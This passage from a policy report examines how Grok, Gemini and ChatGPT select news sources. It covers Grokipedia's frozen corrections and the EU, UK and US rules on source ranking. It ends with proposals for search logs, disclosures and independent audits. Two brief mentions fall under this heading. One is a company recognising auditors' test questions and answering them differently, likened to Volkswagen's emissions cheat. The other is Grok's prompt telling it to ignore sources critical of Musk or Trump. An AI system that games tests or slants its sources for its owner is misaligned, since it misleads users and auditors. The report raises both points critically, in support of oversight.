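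Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Musk almost seemed to be building a "vertically integrated, centrally controlled knowledge production system". Rivals that cite Grokipedia extend that system's reach beyond the parts Musk controls.

### The stalled corrections

For several months in 2026, Grokipedia also stopped correcting its articles. In its early months, the median suggested edit had received a decision in about three minutes. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions after about 24 April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were awaiting a decision.

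To test whether Grok was only avoiding sensitive subjects, they submitted an uncontroversial fact, that SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had sold shares to the public in June. That suggestion stalled too. They also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes in the article text. xAI made no announcement, so readers and other companies' search tools had no clear sign that the articles were out of date.

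The public log of edits was also unreliable. After xAI apparently rewrote Grokipedia on 14 March, the log began to list some accepted corrections as rejected, even when the corrections were still in the articles.

The freeze was a particular danger for articles on current events. If the ferry had sunk on 23 April and Grok had written an article that evening, the first day's death toll could have stayed in the article all summer. By 30 September, Grok had begun to check some entries and process readers' suggestions again, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026).

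## Rules for developers that own the platform their model searches

xAI could decide alone how to stop Grok 4 from looking up Elon Musk's views, because it owned the model, the search tool and the platform that Grok was searching. Google is in a similar position with Gemini, Google Search and YouTube. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules that bind these companies with illegal posts or market power in mind, so only a few of the rules affect which sources an assistant reads.

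### What the two companies own

xAI bought X in March 2025. SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI in February 2026, according to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a summary of the document SpaceX filed before it sold shares to the public. In an amended filing, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the company said it would be a "controlled company" under the rules of the Nasdaq exchange. This means that one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. At SpaceX that person is Musk, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him on how the company runs Grok or X.

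SpaceX presented the link between X and Grok to investors as an advantage. Social Media Today quotes the company's claim that Grok has "continuous, proprietary access to real-time data inflows" from X, where people post about 350 million times a day.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) confirmed in October 2025 that Google had "substantial and entrenched market power" in search.

| | xAI and X | Google |
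|---|---|---|
| Material it hosts | Posts, Community Notes, Grokipedia | YouTube videos |
| Ranking it controls | X's feed and its search of posts | Google Search, AI Overviews, YouTube |
| Rivals' access | Programmers can search X through xAI's tool | Google declined OpenAI's request to use its search engine |
| Instructions to the model | Grok's system prompts | Gemini's system prompts |
| What outsiders can see | Part of the feed's code, some prompts, Grok's public replies | General guidance on ranking, and the queries and cited links that programmers receive from Gemini |

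Most pages in Google's index belong to other people, and rivals can usually crawl them too, but posts on X are hard to search in bulk without X's cooperation. X's payments for popular posts influence what people write, and Google has similar influence over people who make videos for YouTube.

### The case for and against joint ownership

A company that owns both the platform and the model has advantages in handling news. It can search posts moments after people publish them, without waiting for a crawler. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Grok began citing a Community Note about a fake airport video almost as soon as the note appeared. Such a company can also fix an error wherever it arose, whether in the index, the ranking or the model.

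Users also know whom to hold responsible when xAI or Google gets something wrong, because each owns the platform its model searches and can't blame another company. If ChatGPT gives an outdated death toll for the ferry, OpenAI could blame an outside search provider, and the provider could blame the queries that ChatGPT wrote.

A company that owns the platform its model searches can also favour its own material, refuse data to rivals and researchers, and control both the evidence and the model that interprets it. If X moved posts that blame the ferry operator far down its search results, Grok could summarise the top posts accurately and still mislead its users. Anyone who compared the answer with its citations would find nothing wrong.

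In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own shopping comparison service a better position in search results than competing services, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Google (2026) said in its reply to a CMA consultation that it gives its own products no special treatment. Nobody has shown that X's search favours Musk's posts, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

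### The EU's Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, is the law that comes closest to regulating lawful but one-sided sources. It puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

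Article 34, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lists risks beyond illegal content, including harm to "the freedom and pluralism of the media". A search tool could therefore create a systemic risk by returning pages from only one side of a dispute, even if every page was accurate and legal.

Google Search, YouTube and Twitter (now X) were among the first services the European Commission designated under the Digital Services Act, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *DSA*. ChatGPT joined them on 31 August 2026, and the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classifies it as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the stricter duties that come with designation.

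Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and how this affects publishers' visibility. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. However, many conversations involve no search, and it is unclear whether the DSA's stricter duties cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system", which a company must include in its assessment. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argued for classifying ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform.

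ChatGPT's new status also gives researchers rights to data. Researchers vetted by regulators can request data to study systemic risks, while others, including non-profits, can collect publicly accessible data from ChatGPT's interface. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is already using the right to request data to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. A similar request to OpenAI could in principle cover the pages that ChatGPT's search tool retrieved but did not cite.

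The main weakness is that each company decides what to include in its own assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If X is allowed to leave Grok out, it does not have to consider how Grok's choice of sources affects media pluralism.

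### The Commission's cases against X

The European Commission could settle that question in an investigation of Grok that it opened in January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The inquiry will examine whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission also extended an older investigation of X's feed to cover X's planned switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

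The second investigation concerns the ranking of posts in people's feeds. Neither investigation focuses on the sources Grok uses to answer questions about the news. Still, a decision requiring X to assess Grok would make it harder for X to ignore those sources in future reports.

In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for several breaches, including obstacles that prevented researchers from getting data independently, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop forbidding them to scrape it. The EU's board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. X has six months to carry out the plan, according to the European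 Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case.

Access to public data would help researchers check whether false posts about the Minab school came before Grok's wrong answers, but they still could not see which posts Grok's search tool had returned.

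### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act adds little on this subject. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks. These duties apply to the model, not to the search tool, which is part of the product built around it. The public summary therefore doesn't cover the pages the product retrieves to answer questions about current events.

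The AI Act also requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but this does not help anyone judge the sources. For models built into very large platforms and search engines, the Act's introductory text relies mainly on the DSA's risk rules. X's failure to assess Grok under the DSA matters more because the AI Act imposes no duties of its own on source selection.

### Britain's rules on Google's ranking

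British rules address source selection more directly, but only at Google. The CMA can set conduct requirements only for companies with "strategic market status". So far these are Apple and Google, so it can't currently set them for X or xAI.

The most relevant requirement is in the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, and it takes effect on 17 December 2026. Google must rank unpaid search results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including those inside AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search. It may not take into account whether a publisher:

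- advertises on Google
- has another commercial arrangement with Google
- has kept its content out of Google's AI features
- has used its legal rights against Google

Google must also apply the same criteria to its own products and to equivalent ones from other companies.

The CMA counts anyone who puts content on the web as a publisher. If the ferry operator buys advertising from Google, Google cannot rank the operator's denial higher for that reason. A newspaper also cannot get a better position in AI Overviews by selling Google a licence. A YouTube clip of the rescue should have to meet the same standard as a clip on a competing video site.

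The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) has several limits. It does not define "objective", even though some companies asked for criteria that outsiders could verify. New search features can be exempt from the equal-treatment rule for up to six months. Google must explain its ranking and announce important changes in advance, but it need not publish information that could help people manipulate the results. Google must tell the CMA if 50 publishers complain about the effects of a change within 30 business days, so a complaint from a single local newspaper is not enough to trigger that step.

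The wording also covers the search results inside an AI answer but not the text the model writes from them, so Google could comply fully while an AI Overview stressed one side's arguments. The DSA can cover the effects of the whole answer, but it gives no specific test for ranking the sources.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains a second requirement. Google must let publishers keep pages it collects for Search out of AI training and out of "grounding", the use of retrieved pages to support an AI answer. The controls must also cover Google's AI products outside Search, including the Gemini assistant. Google may not demote a site in ordinary results for using these controls. British publishers should therefore be able to stay out of AI Overviews without losing visibility in Google Search.

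This gives publishers more power over the source pool, but it could make answers worse. Sites rated highly for factual reporting have blocked AI systems far more often than other sites. If they also use the new controls more often, less reliable pages could make up a larger share of what Google's AI products read.

The ranking requirement does not cover the Gemini assistant, which the CMA left out when it gave Google strategic market status, a decision it is keeping under review. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research institute, raised concerns in *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google’s General Search Services* (2025) about treating Gemini as an ordinary "user" of Google's search engine. Another Google team might be able to negotiate with Google's engineers for better access, which an ordinary user cannot do. In *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements*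 (2026), the institute argued that the proposed rules did not address the causes of Google's market power.

In September 2026, the CMA (2026) proposed that Google let people choose an AI assistant as their search service on Android phones and in the Chrome browser. Any service on the choice screen would have to attribute publishers' content fairly. The CMA expects to decide by the end of the year.

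### American remedies and the policy on neutrality

An American court took another approach after Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025, he ordered Google to give qualified competitors some data from its index and its users' searches, and to sell them search results for a limited period. AI companies that compete with Google's search engine could qualify. Mehta also restricted exclusive distribution deals, including deals for the Gemini app, but did not force Google to sell Chrome. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

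These remedies could give a competing assistant more sources to search without specifying which sources any assistant should use. They do not apply to X, which was not part of the case.

Federal policy on political neutrality concerns models' output. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards for truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It does not regulate the chatbots that the public uses. Suppliers can disclose ideological judgments through system prompts, specifications, evaluations or other documents, but the order does not specifically require them to disclose the sources a model retrieves.

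Yang and colleagues found that a neutral instruction cannot fully make up for one-sided documents. A supplier could therefore publish an impeccable system prompt for a product that gives slanted answers.

A broader American law on source selection would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's decisions about which posts to display as protected expression. That case concerned social media feeds, so it leaves open how far that protection extends to an assistant's choice of sources.

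### Logs and test questions

The most informative new rule would require developers to log, for each answer, the search queries, everything the search tool returned and the pages the model opened. Users discovered Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts because the app displayed part of such a log. A full log could also show whether Grok read false posts before it misidentified the video from Minab.

The strongest objection to publishing search logs is privacy, since queries can include a user's location or facts from earlier conversations. Spammers could also study published logs to learn which pages a search tool favours. Regulators could reduce both risks by giving logs only to vetted auditors, who would ask their own test questions.

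Auditors would not need millions of answers. Suppose a platform's search tool returns at least one of the owner's pages for 10% of test questions, and the auditors want to know whether a ranking change has raised that to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level, they need:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

That is about 680 questions before the change and another 680 after it. A rise would still need investigation, because the owner's pages might have become more useful or the news might have changed. Auditors could limit the effect of changing news by running both rankings on the same day.

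A company could also recognise the test questions and treat them differently. Volkswagen did something similar with software that reduced its cars' emissions during official tests. Auditors would have to make their questions look like ordinary ones and send some through ordinary accounts.

### Disclosure, labels and audits

Developers could also publish the names of their search providers and of the publishers they pay. Outsiders would then not have to infer ChatGPT's providers, as Rudzki did, and could compare how often ChatGPT cited a publisher before and after a licence began. Companies would object that their contracts are confidential, but a list of names and dates need not reveal prices. The list would not reveal much about ranking, so it could supplement logs but not replace them.

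Labels on owner-linked sources would be easy to add and understand. Gemini could mark YouTube as a Google service, and Grok could do the same for X posts and Grokipedia articles. But like NewsGuard's labels, these would come too late to change the answer, and they wouldn't cover pages the answer doesn't cite. Most of the Grok fact-checks that Wack and Warren studied contained nothing to label.

Independent audits, which the DSA already requires, could go deeper. But the company pays the auditor, who may be lenient to keep the company's business. A regulator could choose the auditor instead and have the company pay.

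Deciding what the audit should test is harder. An auditor doesn't need to decide which videos are true to check whether a search tool applies the same criteria to YouTube and other video sites. But to check whether the sources on a war are "balanced", the auditor would need a view on which positions deserve space.

### A duty to offer rival search tools

A more ambitious rule would require developers to let people connect a model to another company's search tool. Researchers could then ask Gemini the same question with Google's index and with a rival's, which would separate the index's influence from the model's. Readers could check a disputed answer the same way. A matching rule for platforms would let other companies' models search X on the same terms as Grok.

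Google and xAI could reply that they paid to build these systems and that competitors should not get them for free. The American remedy partly meets this objection by making competitors pay for search results. A model may also work less well with a tool that its developer did not use in training. Wider access to X would also give many more companies people's posts, including some that they later delete.

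Even offering users a good choice of search tools might have little effect on ordinary users, since most people keep the default settings. It could mainly help the few researchers and journalists who would compare the tools. The CMA's proposed choice screens would let people choose an assistant but not the search tool inside it, so they would not provide this benefit.

### Who decides which sources are reliable

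Governments can also decide directly which outlets a search tool may return. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and the Commission told search engines that the ban covered their results. This excluded everything from those outlets, including any accurate articles. Supporters could point to a real propaganda campaign in wartime, but a government could use the same power to silence its critics.

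Official sources are not always a safe alternative, because a government can take pages down or publish false ones. Most models in the experiments with invented sources already favoured government agencies. A rule telling assistants to favour official sites could strengthen that tendency exactly when the government had something to hide.

Pressure can also be indirect. DSA fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, and the law does not specify how plural a set of sources must be, so a cautious developer might favour outlets it expects the Commission to approve of, even if no official asks it to.

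Leaving the choice of sources entirely to platform owners is also risky. Users could read Grok's instructions, so they noticed one telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. They might not have noticed a similar change to X's search ranking. A regulator could require xAI to give auditors a record of such changes without ruling on whether the accusations were true.
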